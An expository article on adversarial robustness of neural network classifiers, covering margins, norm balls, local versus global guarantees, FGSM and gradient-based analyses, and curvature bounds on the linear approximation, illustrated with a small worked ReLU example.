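# Local sensitivity and global robustness guarantees for deep networks

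## What is being claimed when a network is called robust

A neural network is called robust if small changes to its input do not change its decision. Many accurate networks are not robust. An attacker can often take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and compute noise, usually invisible to a person, that makes the network assign the photograph to another class when added to it. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. They want to know whether such examples exist for a given network and how far they are from the original inputs.

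Researchers call a network robust on the basis of three kinds of result, which differ mostly in the set of inputs they cover. Sensitivity analysis takes the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, which measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change. Verification attempts to prove that no change up to a stated size, in any direction, alters the decision. The third kind of result is a report that someone attacked the network and failed.

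### Scores, margins and one small network

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns one number per class, the score. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In the standard design, which Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, set out, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and then applies a nonlinear function entry by entry. The usual choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

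ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A neuron with a positive input is active and passes it on unchanged, while one with a negative input is inactive and outputs zero. Everything else in such a network is linear, so its graph bends only where a neuron switches on or off.

Robustness depends on the lead of the winning class over the runner-up. Write s_j(x) for the score of class j at input x, and let c be the class that the network predicts for the original, unaltered input. The margin is

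f(x) = s_c(x) − (the largest s_j(x) among the other classes j)

The class c stays fixed while x varies. If f(x) falls below zero, some other class has overtaken c and the decision has changed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on verifying deployed networks, adds one layer to the network that subtracts the scores, so checking whether the class changes becomes checking whether some outputs stay positive. This definition doesn't require c to be the correct class, so a network can be very robust on an input it misclassifies.

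A network with one input and two classes is small enough to check every method against. Let class A have the score 0.5 + 0.5 ReLU(x + 1) and class B the score 10 ReLU(x − 0.1). The margin of A over B is then

f(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 ReLU(x + 1) − 10 ReLU(x − 0.1)

Each ReLU has one switching point, at −1 and at 0.1, and these cut the line into three straight pieces.

| Inputs | Active neurons | f(x) | Slope |
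|---|---|---|---|
| x below −1 | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| x from −1 to 0.1 | ReLU(x + 1) | 1 + 0.5x | 0.5 |
| x above 0.1 | both | 2 − 9.5x | −9.5 |

The graph is a flat shelf at 0.5, then a gentle ramp up to a peak of 1.05 at x = 0.1, then a cliff. The cliff crosses zero at x = 2/9.5, or about 0.2105. Take x = 0 as the original input, where the margin is 1 and the network predicts A. Moving left never does any harm, since the margin there stays at 0.5 or more. Moving right does harm as soon as x passes 0.2105, so that number is the true smallest harmful change. (The slope at 0 is 0.5, which makes left look like the dangerous direction.)

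Here the answer comes from drawing the whole graph. Nobody can do that for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

### Norms, balls and the usual budget

When an input consists of more than one number, "a change of size 0.2" has a definite meaning only after we choose a norm, which is a way of measuring size. Robustness research mostly uses three norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest absolute change in any single number, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ball around an input x₀ is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of it, and ε is called the perturbation budget. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) notes that for inputs of two numbers, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond.

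The customary budgets for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses these budgets, and uses 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The denominator is 255 because image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to eight steps, about 3 per cent of the range.

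Even a change this small allows too many images to test one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Counting only whole steps, each number can take any of 17 values independently of the rest, so the ball around one mid-toned image contains 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets also allow different changes. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the ℓ2 budget allows a single value to move by 127 steps if no other value changes. Neither ball contains the other, so at these sizes a guarantee in one norm does not imply a guarantee in the other, and a claim that omits the norm is incomplete.

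Croce and colleagues took thresholds such as 8/255 from earlier work, where researchers had chosen them to be small enough that the true class of an ordinary image should stay the same throughout the ball. They call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. A photograph shifted sideways by two pixels, for example, still shows the same object but usually lies far outside the ball.

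### One point, one ball, the whole domain

A first-order sensitivity concerns a single point. For input number i it is the derivative

∂f/∂xᵢ (x₀) = the limit of [f(x₀ + h·eᵢ) − f(x₀)] / h as h goes to 0

where eᵢ is a change of one unit in input i alone. Because h shrinks to zero, the value is the same whatever the function does at any fixed distance from x₀. In the example network it is 0.5 at x = 0, and it would still be 0.5 if the cliff began at 0.001.

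A ball guarantee covers every input within the budget of one given input:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: f(x) > 0

In the example, the guarantee holds for ε = 0.2 but not for ε = 0.22. It concerns only the sign of the margin, so it holds for ε = 0.2 even though the margin drops from 1 to 0.1 between x = 0 and x = 0.2.

A domain-wide guarantee has no given input. It covers all pairs of neighbouring inputs in a domain D. In the version that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use, give or take a strict inequality, it reads

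for every x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, and every class j: |s_j(x) − s_j(x′)| ≤ δ

The formula limits how far the scores may move and does not require both inputs to get the same class. On a connected domain, no network that predicts more than one class could meet that requirement, because it has a boundary somewhere, with inputs close together on either side. Limiting the scores instead means that somebody has to choose a second number, δ. For the example network on the domain from −1 to 1, with ε = 0.1, the smallest δ that works is 1, since the score of class B rises by 1 over any interval of length 0.1 on the steep part.

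A long list of ball guarantees is not a domain-wide guarantee. Katz and colleagues warn that a property checked at one input need not hold at unchecked inputs, and their experiment supports this. They tested one network from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each that implements a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For each of five arbitrary inputs, they checked whether any score could change by 0.01 or more within a ball of radius 0.018. At three of the inputs, none could. At the other two, their verifier, Reluplex, found a counterexample, and at one of those a score could change even by 0.02. Five inputs are a very small sample, but they show that the answer can vary from input to input within one network.

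Testing more inputs is of limited help. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that the common practice of estimating robustness over the whole domain from the balls around a test set guarantees nothing about unseen balls. They also found that in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that look rather alike, the two closest test images are still 0.33 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale where black to white is 1. With any perturbation budget below half that distance, the balls around test images do not touch.

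Researchers settle for lists of balls largely because domain-wide guarantees take more computation. A ball guarantee has one unknown input, x, whereas a domain-wide guarantee has two, x and x′. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the essential difference in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. With two unknown inputs, a verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report that the previous limit for one variant of the domain-wide claim was 15 ReLU neurons and that they verified networks with 500. They say tools for ball guarantees handle thousands.

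### Two meanings of "local", two of "global"

The verification literature calls a ball guarantee "local robustness" and a domain-wide guarantee "global robustness". Both adjectives already had a meaning in sensitivity analysis, which developed around computer models in fields such as climate science and economics. There, a local method computes derivatives at one fixed point, so its results cover only infinitesimal changes. In verification, as Katz and colleagues explain, "local" refers to a neighbourhood of x₀. This neighbourhood has a definite size, so a local robustness result covers every change up to ε.

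"Global" is more confusing, because both fields use it to refer to the whole domain, but a global claim is about the worst case in verification and usually about an average in statistics. Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations as all the inputs vary at random over their ranges. The Morris method changes one input at a time from several random starting points and averages the effects. These averages are good for ranking inputs by importance, but they can hide a region where the output changes sharply. The average steepness of the example network is 4.55 over the domain from −1 to 1. It is half that over the domain from −3 to 1, which includes more of the flat region, although the steepest slope is 9.5 in both.

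*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that verification researchers have no agreed definition of global robustness. One proposal, from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), allows the network to output an extra class meaning that its prediction cannot be certified at that input.

### Attacks bound the answer from above, proofs from below

Each input has a smallest harmful change, whose size was 0.2105 in the example. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, call this size r₀ and describe it as the radius of the largest ball around the input in which the decision never changes. For a real network r₀ is generally unknown, but successful attacks give upper bounds on it and proofs give lower bounds.

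An attack is a search for a harmful input. Suppose we try x = 0.5 on the example network. The margin there is −2.75, so the decision has changed and r₀ is at most 0.5. A better attack uses x = 0.22, where the margin is −0.09, and lowers the upper bound to 0.22. Now suppose someone proves the ball guarantee for ε = 0.2. Then no harmful input lies within 0.2, so r₀ is at least 0.2. Without drawing the graph, we now know that r₀ is between 0.2 and 0.22.

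A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. A search that only moves left from x = 0 will always fail, but r₀ is still 0.2105. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attack algorithms are not optimal, so they tend to overestimate the change needed to fool a network, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound on that change.

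What a failed proof shows depends on the verifier. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) classifies verifiers by three possible answers: the property holds, it is violated, or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete. If a verifier that is both sound and complete finishes without proving a property, some input must violate that property. If the verifier is only sound, the proof may have failed just because its approximations were too coarse.

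A verifier that is sound and complete can find r₀ to any precision by bisection, which means testing a radius, halving the interval according to the answer, and repeating. But this can take too long, because each ReLU is either active or inactive, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations to examine. The example network has four combinations, one of which cannot occur, but a network with 300 ReLUs has too many to list. Good verifiers skip most of the combinations, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Weng and colleagues proved that for the ℓ1 norm, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of r₀. The annual competition for verifiers therefore compares their speed and scale, with every tool run on the same hardware, as *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition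 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Robust accuracy, the figure that papers most often report, is also bounded from both sides. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly at every point of the ball, so an image that is misclassified consistently across the ball does not count. Attacks give an upper bound on it and proofs a lower one. RobustBench publishes only the upper bound, on the grounds that proofs often understate robustness badly, especially for networks that were not trained for certification. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Of the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from the leaderboard, the most robust at 8/255 classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. For the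 18.3 per cent in between, the attacks found inputs that the network misclassifies, which proves that it is not robust on those images. The 75.28 per cent are images on which all four attacks failed, and a fifth attack could still lower the figure.

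## What a first-order sensitivity analysis computes

A first-order sensitivity analysis replaces the margin f near the original input x₀ with a straight-line approximation. Write g for the gradient of f at x₀, which is the list of all the derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a small change δ of the input,

f(x₀ + δ) ≈ f(x₀) + g·δ

where g·δ means: multiply each derivative by the change in its own input and add up the products. The analysis needs only two things from the network, the margin and the gradient. One forward pass through the layers gives the margin, and one backward pass gives the gradient.

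### One backward pass

The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. Its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output of the layer with respect to every input, is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the nonlinear function at each neuron. For ReLU neurons the slope is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the network has t such layers, and u is the row of weights that turns the last layer's outputs into a margin, then

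g = u · D_t W_t · … · D_2 W_2 · D_1 W_1

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) writes the gradient of a convolutional network in this form, and *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) uses an equivalent form for ReLU networks. Software evaluates the product from the left. Because u is a single row, every intermediate result is too, and one pass returns all 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image. Estimating them by changing one input at a time would take 3,072 extra forward passes.

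The example network has one layer of two neurons, each with an input weight of 1, and u is the row (0.5, −10). At x = 0 the first neuron is active and the second is not, so

g = 0.5 × 1 × 1 + (−10) × 0 × 1 = 0.5

The weight of −10 creates the cliff, but the zero in D removes that weight from the gradient. The gradient depends on which neurons are active at x₀, not on how close the inactive ones are to switching on.

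### The dual norm and the predicted distance

The next step is to find the change δ within the budget ε that lowers the approximation the most. In the ℓ∞ norm each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the rest. The sum g·δ is lowest when every input moves by the full ε against the sign of its own derivative, δᵢ = −ε sign(gᵢ). Input i then contributes −ε|gᵢ|, and the predicted fall is

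ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

The ℓ2 constraint ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε limits the combined change to all the inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is never below −‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it equals that value when δ points opposite to g. The largest predicted fall is therefore ε‖g‖₂, reached at δ = −εg/‖g‖₂.

So an ℓ∞ budget pairs with the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and an ℓ2 budget with its ℓ2 norm. In general, an ℓp budget pairs with the dual norm, which is the ℓq norm for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives this rule for the training loss instead of the margin.

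The decision changes once the fall uses up the margin. Setting the two equal gives the predicted distance to the decision boundary:

predicted distance = f(x₀) / (dual norm of g)

For a linear classifier with two classes, this distance is exact. If the classifier has weights w, the shortest change in the ℓ2 norm that reaches the boundary ends at x₀ − f(x₀)w/‖w‖₂² (*Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey). For a network, the distance is only an estimate. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) refines it by moving to the predicted boundary, taking a new gradient there and repeating.

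With more than two classes, the calculation needs one gradient per rival class, because the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest decision boundary. If a class trails by 1 and the score difference has a gradient of norm 1, the predicted distance to its boundary is 1. If another class trails by 2 but the gradient has norm 10, the predicted distance is 0.2. *DeepFool* takes the smallest of these distances.

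### Why tiny changes add up

Take a linear score with 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01. Moving one input by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.0003. Moving all of them by 8/255, each in the direction that lowers the score, shifts it by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

which is nearly the whole margin of the example network. If a coin toss decides the direction of each input instead, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is about 0.017, or 55 times less. This is why a network can tolerate a good deal of random noise and still fail on chosen noise of the same size.

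Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If n weights have an average magnitude of m, changing each input by at most ε (an ℓ∞ budget of ε) can change the score by up to εmn. This maximum grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. They argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions was enough to cause adversarial examples, which researchers at the time suspected were caused by extreme nonlinearity.

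The growth is slower than the formula suggests, because m also depends on n. Networks usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√d for a neuron with d inputs, which keeps signals at the same scale from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of ReLU networks at the start of training, the sum then grows like d/√d, or √d, so an image with four times as many pixels is only twice as vulnerable. To test this on trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d. Accuracy was the same at every size, so ordinary testing didn't reveal the extra vulnerability. Training against attacks weakened the growth and eventually removed it.

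### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and his co-authors turned the ℓ∞ calculation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It changes the input by

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x₀)

where the loss is the quantity that training minimises, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. With two classes and a correct prediction, raising the loss means lowering the margin, so FGSM makes exactly the change derived above. It costs one backward pass.

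The method finds the worst point in the ball for linear models such as logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25, on a scale where the range from black to white is 1. The attack also worked on networks for which it only approximates the worst point. At the same ε, a network of maxout neurons (which output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. An ε of only 0.007 changed how GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified one ImageNet photograph.

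It is less clear how far this success supports the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly by finding every point at which a network bends along a line. If the explanation held literally, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same linear region, a set of inputs on which no neuron switches and the network is exactly linear. The paper reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network bends more often in the FGSM direction than in random directions.

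This refutes exact linearity, but a linear approximation can stay accurate across many bends if each one changes the gradient only a little. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues have evidence that it often does. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences at many strengths, then attacked them using repeated small gradient steps. The average size of the gradient predicted how often the attack succeeded, almost regardless of the defence. However, they limited the perturbations to 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, about a sixth of the customary 8/255, and a linear approximation is more likely to be accurate over a shorter distance. They also say that higher-order terms may dominate for changes of finite size.

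### The example network

When the input is a single number, all the norms reduce to the absolute value, so the dual norm of the gradient at x = 0 is 0.5. The margin is 1, so the predicted distance is 1/0.5 = 2. Since the slope is positive, the predicted harmful direction is left, towards x = −2.

Both predictions are wrong. The margin never reaches zero on the left, and the true boundary is to the right at 0.2105, so the estimated distance is too large by a factor of 9.5. Repeating the calculation, as *DeepFool* does, fails here because the slope at −2 is zero and the next step would divide by that slope.

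At a budget of 0.3, first-order analysis predicts that the margin can fall by at most 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The FGSM step goes to −0.3, where f(−0.3) = 0.85. That is exactly the predicted value, and the attack has failed. A step of the same size to the right gives

f(0.3) = 2 − 9.5 × 0.3 = −0.85

so class B wins and the network isn't robust at this budget. The approximation predicted 1.15 there, and the missing 2.0 is the remainder, the part of a change that the gradient does not predict.

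Someone who saw only the attack's result, a margin of 0.85 at the supposedly worst point of the ball, might well call the network safe. FGSM tests only one point of the ball per run, including when the input is an image.

### What a gradient can prove

A gradient can prove that a network is vulnerable, under a condition on how it behaves nearby. Suppose we walk from x₀ in the direction −g, and that out to some distance R the gradient never differs from g by more than a third of g's length. The margin then falls at a rate of at least two thirds of ‖g‖₂ the whole way, so it reaches zero within

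1.5 × f(x₀) / ‖g‖₂

as long as this is less than R. A harmful change exists, and its size is at most one and a half times the predicted distance. The gradient has to be large relative to the margin because otherwise the walk would leave the stretch on which it is stable.

The example network meets this condition at x = 0.15. The margin there is 0.575 and the slope is −9.5, which gives a predicted distance of 0.0605. The slope stays at −9.5 for all larger x, so the prediction is exact and the margin reaches zero at x = 0.15 + 0.0605 = 0.2105.

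A small gradient at one point does not guarantee that the decision boundary is far away. At x = −2 the slope is zero, so the predicted distance to the boundary is infinite, but the actual distance is 2.21. A small gradient at every point of a ball would rule out a harmful change inside it, but a backward pass gives the gradient at only one point.

A large gradient without the stability condition isn't a proof either, since the margin can fall steeply at first and then level off before reaching zero. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) makes this point and treats a large gradient only as an indication. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019), which trains networks to have stable gradients, stresses that a stable gradient may be large or small.

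### Random networks that a gradient step provably fools

Several theorems establish both properties for networks with random weights. The simplest case is a linear classifier whose d weights are random with variance 1/d. If the input's entries are around 1, its length ‖x‖ is about √d and the score is typically around 1. The gradient is the list of weights, and its length is also about 1. The boundary is therefore roughly 1 away from the input, or ‖x‖/√d. For an input of 3,072 numbers, that is about 1/55 of the input's length, and the fraction shrinks as d grows.

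Daniely and Schacham proved nearly the same result for ReLU networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed non-zero input x, following the gradient for a length of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with a probability that tends to 1 as d grows.

Their proof uses the product of matrices from the backward pass. Scale the input to length √d, and the output is at most about √(ln d) in size. An inactive neuron blanks out one column of the next weight matrix. A random matrix with far more columns than rows can lose a large share of them and still map the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of fixed radius. Within a distance of order √(ln d) from the input, only about ln d of the strongly active neurons in a layer can switch off, which is too few to matter. The gradient therefore stays longer than some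 constant throughout that ball, and a path that follows it pushes the output across zero. (The gradient may turn along the way, because the path turns with it.)

A single gradient step is often enough to find an adversarial example. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved this for random two-layer networks, with a step of about ‖x‖/√d, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, cover a wider range of activation functions and show that the size of the step, relative to the input, tends to zero.

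Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image. Daniely and Mehalel extended the single-step result to these networks in 2026. They assume random Gaussian weights, a constant number of layers, a number of channels that does not grow too fast from layer to layer, and input entries of at most 1. The activation function must be twice differentiable, so the result covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself. Under these assumptions, one gradient step of constant length flips the decision with probability at least 0.95. If most entries of the input are well away from zero, that length is again of order ‖x‖/√d. This is essentially the smallest possible, since even flipping the decision of a random linear classifier takes a step of that order.

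The proof has the same form as the walk above. With high probability, the output is at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a radius of 2a/C. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a.

The theorem describes how vulnerability scales with the size of the input, but its constants are far too loose to give a perturbation budget for a real image. For a single convolutional layer with a smooth version of ReLU, ln(1 + eᶻ) − ln 2, the constants in the proof allow a step of up to about 29,500, while a 224 × 224 colour image with entries of at most 1 has a Euclidean length of at most 388.

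### From random to trained networks

These theorems apply to a trained network only if training preserves enough of the randomness in its initial weights. In lazy training, a case theorists have studied in depth, a very wide network learns its task while each neuron's weights barely move. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, consider two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden neurons and d-dimensional inputs of length 1. They assume that training moves each neuron's weights by at most a constant times 1/√m. Under this assumption, a single gradient step on the input, of order 1/√d, flips the network's decision with high probability.

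The reasoning is again that the output has constant size, while the gradient has norm at least √d/4 and changes by much less than √d nearby. Training can alter the on-off state of only about √m neurons, too few to break these bounds. The result holds simultaneously for all networks within the allowed distance, regardless of which algorithm trained them. Even adversarial training would not help if the weights stayed that close to their starting point.

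The theorem also requires the width m to be at least d^2.4 and at most an unspecified constant times exp(d^0.24). For MNIST images, which have 784 inputs, the lower limit is about 8.8 million neurons and the upper limit is 141 times the constant, so no width meets both limits unless the constant exceeds 60,000. The experiments are better evidence for networks of ordinary size. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell 0s from 1s on MNIST images reduced to between 25 and 784 pixels, and the size of the harmful change closely followed the predicted dependence on d. Robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values, which suggests that the lazy condition accounts for part of the vulnerability.

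Melamed and colleagues drop the condition that weights barely move and assume instead that the training data occupy only some of the input dimensions. Images come close to this. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variance. In a two-layer ReLU network where only the first layer learns, training never changes the weights in the ℓ unused dimensions, because no training example has any component there. Those weights keep their random starting values, and with high probability the gradient in the unused dimensions has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)), where k of the m neurons are active.

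For the reason given above, they prove separately that a harmful change exists. Its length is at most

8√2 · |f(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the current decision. This second theorem needs many more unused dimensions than neurons. With inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, and data confined to exactly 98 dimensions, it covers networks of at most eight hidden neurons. The mechanism suggests a remedy, though, which is to make the leftover weights smaller. Melamed and her co-authors show that smaller starting weights or a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights make such networks more robust in the unused directions, and their experiments suggest that this may carry over to deeper networks.

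## Where the linear approximation stops holding

The gradient g at x₀ predicts that a change δ moves the margin by g·δ. The remainder is the error in this prediction:

R(δ) = f(x₀ + δ) − f(x₀) − g·δ

A positive remainder does no harm, because the margin is then higher than predicted. A negative one can hide a change of decision. But suppose someone proves that R(δ) never falls below −B anywhere in the ball. The gradient term can lower the margin by at most ε times the dual norm of g, so the decision cannot change as long as

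f(x₀) − ε × (dual norm of g) − B > 0

The derivative at x₀ and a bound on the remainder together give a guarantee that holds throughout the ball around x₀. The smallest possible B depends on how the network behaves between x₀ and the edge of the ball.

### Neurons that switch

In the example network at x = 0, the remainder is zero from −1 to 0.1. To the right of 0.1 the margin is 2 − 9.5x and the prediction is 1 + 0.5x, so

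R = (2 − 9.5x) − (1 + 0.5x) = −10(x − 0.1)

The second neuron contributes nothing to the gradient at x = 0, so the remainder of the linear approximation contains the neuron's whole effect, which is −1 at x = 0.2 and −2 at x = 0.3.

To the left of the other switch, at x = −1, the linear approximation underestimates the margin. The prediction keeps falling while the margin stays at 0.5, so the remainder at x = −2 is +0.5.

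Adding a second-derivative term to the approximation would not help, because the second derivative of this network is zero everywhere except at the two kinks, where it does not exist.

### Curvature and Taylor's theorem

The slope of a smooth activation function changes gradually. One such function, softplus, ln(1 + e^(kz))/k, rounds off the corner of ReLU, and a larger k gives a sharper corner. With k = 50 in both neurons of the example network, the slope at x = 0 is 0.433 instead of 0.5 and the second derivative is −3.3, so the cliff has only a small effect on the derivatives there. A quadratic approximation built from these numbers puts the nearest decision boundary at −0.66, still on the wrong side. The second derivative is −125 at x = 0.1, which cannot be determined by any calculation that uses only x = 0.

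Taylor's theorem uses a limit on curvature over the whole ball. The Hessian of f is the table of all second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and its norm is the strongest curvature, upward or downward, along any straight line. If f has continuous second derivatives and the norm of the Hessian is at most K throughout an ℓ2 ball around x₀, then every δ in that ball satisfies

|R(δ)| ≤ (K/2) ‖δ‖₂²

The gradient can drift by at most K per unit of distance, and adding up that drift over a distance r gives Kr²/2. The margin at distance r is therefore at least f(x₀) − ‖g‖₂r − Kr²/2. Setting this to zero gives a radius within which no harmful change exists:

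r = 2f(x₀) / (‖g‖₂ + √(‖g‖₂² + 2K f(x₀)))

When K = 0, the formula reduces to f(x₀)/‖g‖₂, the distance predicted by first-order analysis, and any curvature makes the guaranteed radius shorter. For the smoothed example network, K = 125 gives a guaranteed radius of 0.123, while the true boundary is at a distance of 0.211.

We can also use the same K to prove that a network is vulnerable. If K holds out to a distance of ‖g‖₂/(3K), the gradient changes by at most a third of its length over that distance, which is the stability condition for a walk against the gradient to reach the boundary. If ‖g‖₂² is also greater than 4.5K f(x₀), a harmful change exists within 1.5 times the predicted distance.

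An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains changes of Euclidean length up to ε√d, reached when all d inputs move by ε, so the bound on the remainder becomes Kdε²/2. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, dε² is about 3.02. Even if the gradient is zero, a margin of 1 is guaranteed to stay positive only if K is below about 0.66. With the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the same guarantee holds for any K below 8.

### Inputs that act together

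Two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Consider the margin

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 50x₁x₂

at the origin. Its derivatives are −50x₂ and −50x₁, both zero there, so the predicted distance to the boundary is infinite. Changing one input at a time finds nothing either, because the margin stays at 1 for every value of x₁ as long as x₂ is zero. But f(0.2, 0.2) = 1 − 50 × 0.04 = −1.

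The Hessian of this function has zeros on the diagonal and −50 off the diagonal, so its norm is 50 at every point. The remainder is therefore at most 25r², and the guarantee holds for any radius below 0.2, where 25r² reaches 1. The bound is exact in this case, because along the line x₁ = x₂ the margin falls by the full 25r² and reaches zero at about (0.141, 0.141), which is 0.2 from the origin.

Interactions between inputs are normal in a smooth network. A neuron that computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) has the mixed second derivative w₁w₂σ″, so its inputs interact wherever its activation function σ is curved. A CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of inputs. The norm of the Hessian covers all these pairs, as well as changes to three or more inputs together.

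### Saturation

The activation function tanh levels off at −1 and 1. A neuron on one of these flat ends is saturated and barely responds to small changes in its input. For example, the margin f(x) = tanh(5 − 20x) has a value of 0.9999 and a slope of −0.0036 at x = 0, so the linear approximation predicts that the decision boundary is about 275 away. The true boundary is at x = 0.25, more than a thousand times closer.

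A bound on curvature corrects this error. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 4/(3√3), or about 0.77, in absolute value. The factor of 20 inside the function is squared in the second derivative, which gives K = 0.77 × 400 = 308 and a guaranteed radius of 0.081. This radius is safe but smaller than necessary, because the neuron reaches that curvature only near the middle of the S. Within 0.159 of x = 0, the input to tanh stays above 1.82 and the curvature is at most about 76. Using this local bound as K extends the guarantee to the whole interval, nearly doubling the radius.

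### How depth compounds curvature

For two functions applied in turn, the chain rule gives the second derivative

(h∘u)″ = h″(u) · (u′)² + h′(u) · u″

When two functions are composed, the second derivative of the result is the outer function's second derivative times the square of the inner slope, plus the inner function's second derivative times the outer slope. Take a layer that maps z to 2z + z²/2, which has slope 2 and second derivative 1 at z = 0. Two such layers have a second derivative of 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 at zero. Three have 28 and five have 496, while the slope of the five-layer stack is 32. Each extra layer doubles the slope and roughly quadruples the second derivative. If each layer had slope 1 instead, the second derivative of the stack would equal the number of layers.

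The Hessian of a whole network's output follows the same pattern. It is a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term contains the curvature of that layer's neurons, the slope from those neurons to the output, and the slope from the input to the layer, which enters twice.

### A Taylor model with a bounded remainder

Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, used this sum to build a verifier for networks with smooth activation functions. The verifier performs reachability analysis, finding a region that contains every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs. Earlier tools approximated each neuron by a Taylor series and passed the errors from layer to layer. Sharifi and Fazlyab expand the whole network instead, so their approximation has the network's true gradient at the centre of the input set.

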